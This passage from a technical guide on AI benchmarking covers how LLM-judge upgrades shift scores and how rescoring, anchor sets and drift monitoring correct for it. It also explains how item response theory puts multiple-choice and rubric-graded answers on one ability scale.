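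| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations (+ means more lenient) | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Rank agreement between versions (1 = same order, 0 = unrelated) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
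| Main failure | moved origin | changed order | lost resolution |
| Remedy | calibrate | rescore | withhold |

The two Qwen versions differed mainly in how leniently they graded. The newer one was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was similar for weak, middling and strong proposals. An evaluator can calibrate such a judge by grading a shared set of answers with both versions and working out how to convert one version's scores to the other's.

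With Gemma, the average score hardly changed, and the interval around the change includes zero, so a check of averages would find no problem. But the newer version, Gemma 4, was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Converting old scores to the new scale can't correct for a changed order, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones. The new judge therefore has to grade the old material again. Gemma 4 is arguably the better judge, since it separates sound proposals from flawed ones far more sharply. But it would also have widened the gap between a weak model and a strong one, and a leaderboard that switched to it halfway would have counted the wider gap as progress.

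Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same mark. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished flawed proposals from sound ones, so only the final mark had stopped being useful. Such a judge would give two models almost equal scores however much they differed. The remedy is to keep the old judge or find a setup in which the new one works. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in marks, and the same upgrade caused no collapse on 48 code-review tasks. Evaluators therefore need to test a judge on their own items with their own rubric and prompt, because a good result elsewhere may not carry over.

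These results show that newer judges aren't always harsher, but three upgrades are too few to establish what is typical. Newer judges aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how well successive releases of MiniMax models pick the better of two answers and found no significant improvement in any of nine comparisons between adjacent releases.

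Another possible explanation is that the newer version knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions identical fact sheets about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by at most 0.14 standard deviations, and irrelevant fact sheets narrowed it about as much as relevant ones.

Before an evaluator adopts a new judge, Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 trial gradings on a fixed set that includes clearly sound and clearly flawed answers. They check for the most destructive failure first. The judge is unusable if more than half of its marks are the same, or if the gap between sound and flawed answers is below 0.30 standard deviations. If the old and new judges agree with each other on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a second run, the evaluator should rescore. If only the average has shifted, pushing more than 10% of answers across the selection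 threshold, calibration is enough.

They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, so a later test on OpenAI's models is stronger evidence. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the 48 trial proposals showed a shift of 0.45 standard deviations towards strictness, which called for calibration under the rule. The diagnosis held on the larger pool, but the shift there was 0.73. For Gemma, the trial set overestimated the shift, at 0.30 against 0.11 on the pool. A hand-built trial set seems to identify the kind of failure well but measure its size poorly. Even for Qwen, the cleanest of the three cases, calibration fixed most of the average shift but less than 8% of the variation in shift from proposal to proposal. That may be enough for comparing two models' averages, but not for a statistical model that uses the score on every item.

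### Pinning, storing and rescoring

The easiest way to keep the grader the same is to use an exact dated version of the judge model with the same prompt, rubric and settings. Humanity's Last Exam does this with a dated version of o3-mini. A general model name isn't enough, because the provider can point it at a newer version without notice. Even a dated version is available only as long as the provider keeps it running. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English gradings, when the provider restricted it as a legacy model. Running an open-weight judge on the evaluator's own hardware avoids this problem.

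Every hosted judge will eventually become unavailable, so the evaluator should also store every answer in full, along with the item, the rubric, the judge's version and the mark for each criterion. The next judge can then regrade the same answers, which would be impossible from the marks alone. Rerunning model A later is a poor substitute, because it will write different answers and its developer may have withdrawn it.

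If A's answers were saved, the new judge can grade them again, which educational testers call trend scoring. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, credit Richard Tate with proposing it in 1999 for tests on which grading standards shift between sittings. They studied a licensing test for educators with 80 multiple-choice questions and 7 written ones that made up 30% of the score. The testers mixed the written answers of about 500 randomly chosen people from an earlier sitting in with the new answers, and the same pool of graders scored both, with two graders for each answer. Because the earlier answers hadn't changed, any difference between their old and new marks came from the grading.

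The administrators of that test had asked whether rescoring was worth the cost when the written part counted for so little. It was, because treating the old and new written marks as equivalent produced a large error. Comparing the two groups on multiple choice alone was more accurate over the range where most people scored, but was still off by more than half a raw point. *Equating of Mixed-Format Tests in Large-Scale Assessments* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) likewise found much larger bias in designs without rescoring. Relying on multiple choice alone is especially risky for AI models, since it assumes that a newer model has improved as much at writing answers as at picking them.

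Rescoring old answers can make an unchanged grader look more lenient if the evaluator selects the answers by their original scores. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers to a one-point question, 900 of them good and 100 poor, and makes a mistake on one answer in ten. The grader awards 820 ones and 180 zeros, and half of those zeros belong to good answers. The evaluator then draws 50 ones and 50 zeros, and the same grader marks them again, no more leniently than before. About 45 of the former ones and 25 of the former zeros get a one. The total rises from 50 to about 70, as if the grader had become much more lenient. A random draw of 100 answers would contain 82 ones on average, and the expected total would stay at 82 after rescoring.

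Donoghue and Sgammato's *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025) reports a very large simulation in which this problem affected the usual paired t-test, which compares each answer's old and new marks. The test had the correct false-alarm rate only when the rescored sample had the same distribution of marks as the original. Testing programmes often have good reason to sample differently, because a matching sample would include too few answers at rare score levels to show what went wrong. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of what schoolchildren know, combines the two approaches.

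Their alternative requires each answer to have been marked twice during the original grading. For answers whose first mark was zero, for instance, the test compares the original second marks with the marks that today's graders give. In the example, about half the marks in each set would be ones, so the test would correctly find no drift. The test repeats this comparison at every score level and pools the results. In the simulation, the false-alarm rate stayed around 2%, under the permitted 5%, however the evaluator had chosen the sample.

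Grading with a language model is cheap enough that most benchmark maintainers can rescore every answer instead of a sample, which removes the selection problem. Maintainers who do have to sample should have the old judge grade the sampled answers twice while it is still available.

### The example, rescored

In the invented benchmark, suppose the old judge gave model A its 40% on the open-ended items and the new judge gave model B its 60%. The new judge then grades A's stored answers and awards them 77 of the 160 points, about 48%. The open-ended gain is now 12 percentage points instead of 20, and the other 8 came from the new judge being more lenient. The multiple-choice gain stays at 15 percentage points because a program scored those items by matching letters. With 60% of the weight on multiple choice, the total gain is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 12 = 13.8 percentage points, down from 17.

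The figure of 12 depends on the new judge treating A's and B's answers alike, but Gemma 4 shows that a judge's severity can vary with the quality of the work. Judging can also vary with how hard an answer is to grade. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, used 17 open-weight models to grade students' science answers. Models with similar overall accuracy differed in how fast their accuracy declined on hard-to-grade answers, where mistakes tended to be concentrated on the label "partially correct". If A often writes unclear, incomplete answers and B seldom does, two judges could agree about B and disagree about A.

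Having the old judge grade B's answers tests the assumption by filling the last cell of this table.

| | A's answers | B's answers | Open-ended gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 40% | not yet graded | unknown |
| New judge | 48% | 60% | 12 points |

If the new judge is uniformly more lenient, the old one should give B about 52%, whether the difference is calculated in percentage points or in logits. The gain is then 12 points under either judge. If the old judge also gives B 60%, the judges differ only on A, and the gain is 12 points under the new judge and 20 under the old. Neither figure is wrong, so the report should give a gain of 12 to 20 points on the open-ended part and 13.8 to 17 overall, unless human graders can settle which judge is right about A. This test has to be run before switching, while the old judge is still available.

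### A fixed set of human-graded answers

Rescoring shows how far the judge has moved, but not which version is closer to what the rubric's authors meant. It also becomes laborious on a leaderboard with hundreds of models, some of them without stored answers. Both problems call for an anchor set, which here means a fixed collection of answers with human marks that every version of the judge grades. (Anchors that connect different versions of a test do another job.)

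The set can be small if the aim is only to detect a shift. With 20 essays graded under both versions and a paired test, Sunkavalli would have detected four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, the 19-point change between Claude Opus versions, needed about 100 essays.

When scores fall during continuous monitoring, the evaluator needs to know whether the judge or the product being graded has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem for companies that have a judge grade a live product, and its method would also suit a benchmark that adds models every month. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator records the average gap between the judge's marks and human marks on 200 anchor answers. Then, at every fifth step, the current judge regrades one anchor answer chosen at random. The anchor answers and their human marks never change, so only a change in the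 judge can affect the gap.

The evidence accumulates like the bankroll of a gambler who starts with 1 and keeps betting that the gap has moved. While the judge stays the same, the bets are fair, and the chance that the bankroll ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li tracks ten such bankrolls, one for leniency and one for harshness on each of five criteria, which caps the chance of any false alarm at 10% no matter how long the monitoring lasts. A separate monitor watches the product's own scores. The method attributes a change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm or within a set window after it, and to the product if only the product alarm goes off.

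Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 answers, using real grades and introducing a change after the 300th answer. In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on text summaries, and it never attributed the change to the product. Li notes that this last result is partly built into the method, because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and a lenient judge raises them.

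A second experiment kept the judge but gave it stricter instructions, which lowered scores and could set off the product alarm. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. However, it needs enough anchor answers. With 50 anchor answers and a check at every twentieth step, it detected the Gemini change in only 4 of 60 runs. Under a harsher artificial shift, the same settings led it to attribute the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed.

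Li also tested what he describes as standard industry practice, repeating an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new grade arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance of a false positive. A maintainer who tests for judge drift after every new model would have the same problem. A single comparison between two generations needs only one paired test.

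When old answers are missing and can't be rescored, an anchor set can be used to calibrate the judge instead. The simplest method subtracts the judge's average error on the anchors from all its marks. In Sunkavalli's trial, this correction, based on 100 human-graded essays, removed almost all of the 133-point drop between the two Sonnet versions on average, with an error of about ±13 points in any single application. But the typical error on an individual essay fell only from 191 points to 160. A straight-line conversion reduced it to 154, while a more flexible one reduced it only to 178 because it overfitted the anchor sample.

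Subtracting a constant also can't correct the gain when one judge grades both A and B, because the constant cancels out. A judge distorts the gain if its severity varies with answer quality, and Sunkavalli found signs of this. On two of the four English essay sets, judges marked weak essays too generously, or strong ones too harshly, relative to a trained grader. That pattern would make B's lead over A look too small. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Evaluators who suspect that severity varies with quality should include both weak and strong answers in the anchor set and check the judge's error on each.

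### Longer answers and family resemblance

A pinned judge can still reward something that changes between generations. Newer models tend to write more, and some judges give longer answers higher marks regardless of content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Three of its five judges, including Llama, favoured the padded version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. Claude leaned towards the shorter answer, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges correctly chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases. Longer answers are therefore sometimes better, and an evaluator can't just penalise length. Rescoring with the same judge doesn't help, since it will overrate the newer model's padding again, and switching to a judge with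 the opposite leaning could hide a real gain.

A similar worry is that judges favour models from their own developer. This is hard to test, because a strong developer's judge may score its sibling models highly because their answers are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for the quality of the answers and still found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both the human graders' preferences and those of judges from other families. The remaining effects for Llama, Qwen and Sarvam, an Indian model family, were all below 0.04 standard deviations and well within chance. These results don't contradict each other, as they concern different families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that when every judge in a panel compares every pair of models, evaluators can correct for the confusion between quality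 and favouritism without a verified score for each answer.

If A and B come from the same developer, a constant family bias raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference between them. It would matter more if B resembled the judge more closely than A did, for instance because the developer had trained B on the judge's output. The bias also affects the difference in full if the judge changes between the two tests, say from a rival's model to one of the developer's own. Using a judge from a third developer is a precaution against this, though that judge may have its own bias toward longer or shorter answers.

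Human graders can check for the judge's preferences about length, model family and anything else at once by marking a random sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluator then compares the judge's average error on A's answers with its average error on B's. If the new judge scores A's answers 1 point higher than people do and B's answers 6 points higher, then 5 of the 12 points of open-ended gain come from the judge's error, and the corrected gain is 7.

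## Fitting one ability scale to multiple-choice and graded answers

When the same judge grades both models' answers, their marks are comparable on every item. Item response theory can then be used to estimate each model's ability from these marks, by fitting a curve for each item that relates ability to expected score. A multiple-choice item's curve has a floor because models can guess correctly, while a rubric item's curve passes through several score levels. Both curves depend on the same ability θ, so both formats can contribute to one estimate of the gain.

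### Items marked right or wrong

The one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model, describes each item only by its difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% one logit above it and 88% two logits above it.

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds the discrimination a, which controls how steeply the curve rises:

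P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

As ability rises from one logit below an item's difficulty to one logit above it, the probability of a correct answer rises from 12% to 88% if a = 2, but only from 38% to 62% if a = 0.5. A correct answer to an item with a = 0.5 is therefore much weaker evidence of ability.

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor c for guessing:

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

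The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) suits multiple-choice items, while the two-parameter model (2PL) suits open-ended items with a single right answer. With four options, the 3PL's guessing parameter c is about 0.25, so an AI model whose ability equals an item's difficulty answers correctly about 62.5% of the time.

If all 60 multiple-choice items in the invented benchmark had the same difficulty, a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 0.25, the 3PL would give the same gain as correcting for guessing and taking logits, 1.18. Real items differ in difficulty, and the shortcut then understates the gain. Suppose half the items on a test have difficulty −2, half have difficulty +2, and nobody guesses. A model of ability 0 scores 50% and a model of ability 1 scores 61%. The logit of the overall score rises by only 0.45, although ability rose by 1 logit.

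### Items marked with a rubric

The generalized partial credit model treats a rubric score as a series of steps. For an item scored from 0 to m, each step k has a difficulty b_k, the ability at which scores k − 1 and k are equally likely. The probability of score k is

P(X = k) = exp(S_k) / (exp(S_0) + exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_m)),

where S_0 = 0 and S_k = a(θ − b_1) + … + a(θ − b_k). With only two score levels, this is the 2PL.

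For example, an item scored from 0 to 2 might have discrimination 1 and step difficulties 1 and 2. For a model of ability 1, S_1 is 0 and S_2 is −1, so the three exponentials are 1, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 2.37, gives a 42% chance of 0 points, 42% of 1 point and 16% of 2 points. The expected score is 0.73 points out of 2, or 36.7%.

The graded response model, the main alternative, uses the chance of reaching at least a given score:

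P(X ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β_k))).

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies the graded response model to LLM judges, derives it by assuming that a grader forms a continuous impression of the answer, which the thresholds β_k divide into marks. With thresholds of 1 and 2, an AI model of ability 1 has a 50% chance of at least 1 point and a 27% chance of 2, for an expected score of 38.4%. This is close to the partial credit result. In this example, a one-logit gain from 0 to 1 raises the expected score by 19 percentage points under the graded response model and 20 under the partial credit model. A more practical difference is that graded response thresholds must be in order, whereas partial credit steps can be out of order, which happens when graders rarely award a middle score.

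The scales of the National Assessment of Educational Progress combine 2PL and 3PL items with rubric-scored items, which are fitted with the generalized partial credit model, according to *The Three-Parameter Logistic (3PL) Model* from the US National Center for Education Statistics.

Step difficulties describe an item as a particular judge grades it, so the marks in one fit should all come from the same judge.

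### One likelihood for both formats

The likelihood of an ability is the probability that a model with that ability would produce the marks it actually got. Each item contributes one factor, from whichever curve suits its format:

L(θ) = P_1(x_1 | θ) × P_2(x_2 | θ) × … × P_J(x_J | θ),

where x_j is the mark on item j. The formula assumes that, for a given ability, the marks are independent of one another. The estimate is the value of θ that makes L largest.

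Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice item correctly (discrimination 1, difficulty 0, floor 0.25) and earns 1 point on the rubric item above. The likelihood of these two results is 0.16 at θ = 0, 0.34 at θ = 1, 0.38 at θ = 2 and 0.25 at θ = 3, and it peaks at about θ = 1.7. If the model had got the multiple-choice item wrong, the peak would be at about 0.3. Two items leave a wide range of abilities plausible, and each further item narrows it. A model with perfect marks has no finite estimate, because a higher θ always fits its answers better. Evaluators therefore usually add a prior, an assumption about where most abilities lie, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

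In practice, the evaluator must estimate the item parameters as well as the abilities. The software multiplies the likelihoods of all models in a calibration panel, then searches for the abilities and item parameters that best fit the whole table of marks.

The fitted model also determines how much each format counts. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) explains that under the Rasch and partial credit models, an ability estimate depends only on the unweighted point total. Under the 2PL and the generalized partial credit model, each item is weighted by its discrimination. Under the 3PL, the weight also depends on ability, because a weak AI model's correct answer is more likely to be a guess. For the multiple-choice item above, a correct answer gets 0.35 of full weight at θ = −2 and 0.99 at θ = 3.

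These weights reflect which items separate the models in the panel, and they can give models with the same average different abilities. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average score, measured as the average probability a model assigned to the correct option, for MMLU's questions on high school government and politics. The models fell into several curved bands, one of which consisted mostly of models built on Mistral. Models with similar averages had different abilities depending on their family. An evaluator who thinks certain items matter more should set the weights by hand, because an item's discrimination does not measure its importance.

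### Choosing a zero and a unit

The data can't determine the origin or the unit of the ability scale, so the evaluator has to fix both by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the curves depend on ability and difficulty only through the difference θ − b. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves them unchanged.

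One convention sets the mean of the test-takers' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. NCES uses it for a provisional scale before converting results to the published one, and Land and Bikel use it for their panel of 114 models. Another convention sets the scale using the items. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2PL to rate how relevant documents are to search queries, with documents as the test-takers and five yes/no criteria as the items. It sets the criteria's average difficulty to 0 and their average discrimination to 1.

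The choice of scale affects how large a gain looks. Suppose model A has ability 0.5 and model B has 1.3 on a scale where zero is the panel's average and the unit is its standard deviation. The evaluator adds a batch of newer models, which moves the panel's average to 0.5 and its standard deviation to 1.6 in the old units. On the new scale, A is at 0 and B is at 0.5, so the gain has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 although no answer changed. The two fits must be linked before their gains can be compared.

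Differences between programs can cause a smaller error. Some programs, including the one Takayama and Shimizu used, multiply the exponent by 1.702 so that the logistic curve closely matches the cumulative normal curve. The discriminations these programs estimate are therefore smaller by the same factor.

An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by also reporting the gain as a change in expected score on a named set of items. Expected scores are calculated from the probabilities, which don't depend on the ability scale's origin or unit.

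### Ceilings and item information

The two example items show how the same gain in ability can produce different gains in score.

| Ability θ | Multiple-choice: expected score | Rubric item: expected score | Multiple-choice: information | Rubric item: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 16.5% | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 79.8% | 36.7% | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 63.3% | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 83.5% | 0.03 | 0.29 |

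A rise in ability from θ = 0 to 1 adds 17 points to the multiple-choice score and 20 to the rubric score. An equal rise from 2 to 3 again adds 20 points to the rubric score but only 5 to the multiple-choice score, which is already near its maximum. With the two items weighted equally, the first generation appears to gain 19 points and the second 13. This difference could mislead a reader into concluding that progress had slowed by a third, or that the second generation had improved mainly at writing answers.

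The last two columns show Fisher information, which measures how precisely an item locates a model's ability. For a 2PL item it is a²P(1 − P), which peaks at a²/4 when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty. For a 3PL item it is

I(θ) = a² × ((1 − P) / P) × ((P − c) / (1 − c))²,

and for a generalized partial credit item it is a² times the variance of the score at that ability. Information adds up across independent items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

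At θ = 3, one rubric item provides as much information as about nine of the multiple-choice items. A test with 60 copies of the multiple-choice item would measure ability with a standard error of 0.33 logits at θ = 0 and 0.71 at θ = 3. Adding 40 copies of the rubric item would reduce these to 0.22 and 0.27. (All four figures assume that the item parameters are known exactly.) Converting a near-perfect score to logits therefore doesn't remove the ceiling effect, because large and small gains in ability still produce nearly the same score.

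Guessing also reduces the information an item provides, especially at low ability. The guessing floor lowers the multiple-choice item's information from 0.25 to 0.15 at θ = 0, and from 0.10 to 0.03 two logits below the item's difficulty. Very hard open-ended items are therefore poor at measuring how weak an older model was, but still better than very hard multiple-choice items, which are nearly useless for it.

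Informative items differ between models, so an evaluator can choose items separately for each model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted 2PL models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many stages of training, each time picking the item that was most informative at the model's current ability estimate. They judged the method by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. Compared with an existing method that also used 10 items per benchmark, adaptive selection cut the average error in rank from 20.0 places to 10.1. Against a method that used 143 items, the difference was negligible (8.6 against 8.7). Adaptive selection seems to help mainly when very few items can be used, which matters more for items that are expensive to grade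 than for multiple choice.

### Language models as test-takers

An exam board can calibrate an item on thousands of students, but a benchmark may have results from only a few dozen models. A hypothetical benchmark with 60 multiple-choice items and 40 rubric items would need 380 parameters, 3 for each multiple-choice item and 5 for each rubric item (one discrimination and four steps). With 20 models, the evaluator would have to estimate up to five parameters per item from 20 scores, and the judge may never have awarded some of the score levels.

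Item discrimination is hard to estimate from a small panel of models. If every strong model solves an item and every weak one fails it, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination grows, so the estimate has no finite value. Items that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, carry no information about discrimination. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) handles a benchmark with far more items than models by dropping these constant items and placing priors on the remaining parameters. The priors keep the estimates finite, but with few models they also determine much of the result.

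In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in the item parameters falls with the square root of the number of models, and the error in an ability falls with the square root of the number of items. Halving the error in the item difficulties therefore takes four times as many models. Asking a model the same question again reduces the noise in its result but doesn't add a test-taker.

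A large leaderboard is less varied than its number of models suggests. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted a 2PL to 1,000 open-weight models' answers to MMLU's 14,042 questions, about 14 million responses. The 1,000 models included only 869 distinct sets of weights, which came from 50 combinations of base family and size. Paquin and Jain also split the panel randomly into two halves of 500 and fitted each separately, and the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.99. This is good evidence that the estimates are stable for models like those in the panel, but weaker evidence for a new family, because both halves drew on the same 50 combinations.

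Related models tend to fail on the same items, so a family with many members on the leaderboard has a large influence on which items count as hard. If that family learned a topic well in training, questions on the topic will be estimated as easy, and a model from outside the family will get little credit for answering them. Land and Bikel limited this problem by choosing their 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlating at 0.8 or more. Hofmann and colleagues excluded relatives of the six models under test from their calibration panel. An evaluator comparing A and B should probably exclude their relatives too, because earlier releases in the same line could bias the item parameters towards what that line does well.

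The general ability of the models in the panel also matters. In Takayama and Shimizu's MMLU data, which covered 6,544 leaderboard entries, the average discrimination was 1.93 for high school government and politics but only 0.16 for high school mathematics. The fit gave 121 of the 270 mathematics items a discrimination of zero. These items have no meaningful difficulty, because estimating b involves dividing by the discrimination. They may still separate strong models well, but this can't be detected with a panel of mostly weaker models. An evaluator who calibrates on last year's models may therefore give almost no weight to the items on which this year's models improved most.

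Predicting difficulty from a question's text is not yet a good substitute for testing more models. Paquin and Jain trained a regression to predict difficulty from a numerical summary of each MMLU question and its options, and it explained only about 13% of the variance. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the difficulty of rubric criteria from their wording. Its predictions correlated with observed difficulty at 0.38 to 0.48.

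A simulation can show whether a panel is large enough. Cong and colleagues treated their fitted model as the truth, generated artificial marks from it, fitted the model again to those marks and compared the new estimates with the originals. If the second fit doesn't recover the discriminations, the first fit probably didn't measure them either. This check can't detect a wrong model, because the artificial data come from that same model.

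### Criteria that share one answer

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate marks, which is valid only if the marks are independent once ability is known (local independence). Ten rubric criteria applied to the same answer break this assumption. If a model misreads the question, it may fail eight criteria at once, and the fit will count one mistake as eight pieces of evidence.

Grading can make criterion scores depend on one another even when the answer itself doesn't. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it assesses at the same time, even for the same answer. Judging each criterion in a separate call reduced halo in Sunkavalli's experiment and should reduce this interference too.

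The usual check is whether two criteria still correlate after the model accounts for ability. For the five criteria used by Schmidt and colleagues, the average correlation between raw verdicts was 0.60, but it fell to 0.12 after accounting for each document's fitted score. They conclude that the independence assumption holds. It does for many purposes, but the effect of small correlations grows with the number of criteria. If m criteria share a leftover correlation ρ, the variance of their total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With 5 criteria and ρ = 0.12, the true standard error is about 1.2 times the reported one. With 13 criteria, the average number per task in GDP.pdf, it is nearly 1.6 times.

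The simplest remedy is to merge the criteria. NCES combines related items into a cluster and treats it as one item with several score levels. An evaluator can likewise add up ten yes/no criteria on one answer and fit the total as a single partial credit item scored from 0 to 10. This loses information about which criteria the answer met, but stops the model from counting the same mistake several times. Cong and colleagues instead used a testlet model, which keeps the items separate and adds a term for each combination of test-taker and item group to account for unusually good or bad performance on that group. The testlet model needs many more parameters, so it is harder to fit with a small panel.

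Multiple-choice items can depend on each other too. Paquin and Jain note that MMLU's questions were written in subject blocks, so questions within a subject share sources and style. For their analysis of what makes questions difficult, they put the effective number of independent items closer to 57, the number of subjects, than to 14,042, the number of questions.

### Finding bad items

A wrong answer key can give an item negative discrimination, the reversed pattern that Land and Bikel looked for. However, much of the fitting software requires discriminations to be positive. A reversed item then gets a discrimination near zero, as does an item that merely fails to separate AI models.

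Correlating models' scores on each item with their totals on all the other items avoids this problem. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU, where one question had a correlation of 0.84 and two others had correlations near zero or below. Some generally strong models did worse on those two questions than weaker models did. The correlations also show which question types best separate stronger models from weaker ones. In *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark of 871 items in several formats, the average correlation was 0.51 overall but only 0.25 for true/false questions. No correlation could be calculated for the 40 items that every model answered correctly.

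Land and Bikel's audit used a four-parameter model, which adds to the 3PL a ceiling d, the success rate an extremely strong model would reach. They estimated abilities from well-behaved items and held them fixed while fitting each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that the curve rises with ability, and once with the ceiling at 0, so that it falls. They flagged the items that the falling curve fitted better.

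The two-curve method was only modestly better than simpler methods at the top of the list. Of the 200 items it ranked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, compared with 91.5% when items were ranked by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, and 88% when they were ranked by the simple correlation. Looking for low discrimination in an ordinary 2PL fit reached only 72.5%. The two-curve method's lead grew further down the list. An evaluator who wants to check a few dozen items can use the correlation, while a maintainer auditing a whole benchmark would benefit from the two-curve method.

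The flagged items also help detect contamination. On the preference benchmarks, which ask a model to pick the better of two or more answers, one reward model (a model trained to score answers) agreed with the apparently wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test. If a newer generation agrees with wrong keys much more often than the older one, part of its gain on the other items is also suspect.

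High discrimination doesn't guarantee a good item. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared flawed and sound multiple-choice questions in several datasets and found that contaminated questions were generally easier and less discriminating. But questions that models could answer through a shortcut, and questions with writing flaws, were generally more discriminating. If a flaw misleads weak models but not strong ones, the fit gives the item high discrimination, so someone still has to read the items to catch such flaws.

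Evaluators should also draw the questions they review from the whole benchmark. If they review only the questions that the newest model got wrong, correcting the answer keys can raise its score but not lower it.

### When a simpler model is enough

Yazdani and colleagues tested how much the extra parameters help with rubric scores. GPT-5.5 judged answers from two small models on four datasets, giving a yes/no verdict on each criterion. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. They measured success as the chance of ranking a random "yes" above a random "no", where guessing gives 50%.

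| Method of prediction | Success across all criteria |
|---|---|
| Average of the other verdicts | 69.3% |
| Difficulty and discrimination, ignoring the other verdicts | 74.1% |
| Difficulty and the other verdicts, equal discriminations | 79.4% |
| Difficulty, discrimination and the other verdicts | 79.5% |

Accounting for the difficulty of the criteria helped a great deal, but letting discrimination vary added almost nothing. When Yazdani and colleagues compared answers only within the same criterion, the plain average did as well as either fitted model, at 65.8%. An evaluator comparing models A and B on identical criteria is in a similar position, because the difficulties are the same for both models. The researchers were building a training signal and judged single answers, so the result may not apply exactly to whole benchmarks.

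*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about small leaderboards. It uses item response models to choose criteria for grading open-ended answers, and on one set of financial tasks it needed 49 criteria instead of 131 to reach its target agreement with the full ranking. The paper attributes the benefit with few models to choosing criteria of suitable difficulty, since there was too little data to estimate each criterion's discrimination reliably. It also gives a test for whether the 2PL is worth fitting. Under the lenient version (the Akaike criterion), each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. Under the strict version (the Bayesian criterion), the increase must be more than half the logarithm of the number of observations, or about 4.3 for 50 models and 100 items.

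Testing more AI models can make it possible to fit a more detailed statistical model. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to 189 AI models' answers to 31,554 multiple-choice items from 14 benchmarks, using which wrong option each AI model chose as well as whether it was right. This statistical model predicted unseen answers better than ones that use only right or wrong. A selection of 41 items reproduced the full ranking fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.85).

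For A and B, a plain percentage is the better choice when both models answered the same items under the same judge and conditions, and the claim is only about that benchmark. The evaluator should report the two formats separately and needs no item parameters. A fitted model becomes useful when the two generations answered different items, when one format is near its ceiling, or when the evaluator wants a gain in ability instead of a gain in points. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) argues against simple averages when results are missing and the items differ widely in difficulty. A model tested mainly on the easy items will look too strong, and item response theory can adjust for that. However, part of the evidence comes from simulated data that follow a 2PL, and that part shows how well the method works when its assumptions are true.

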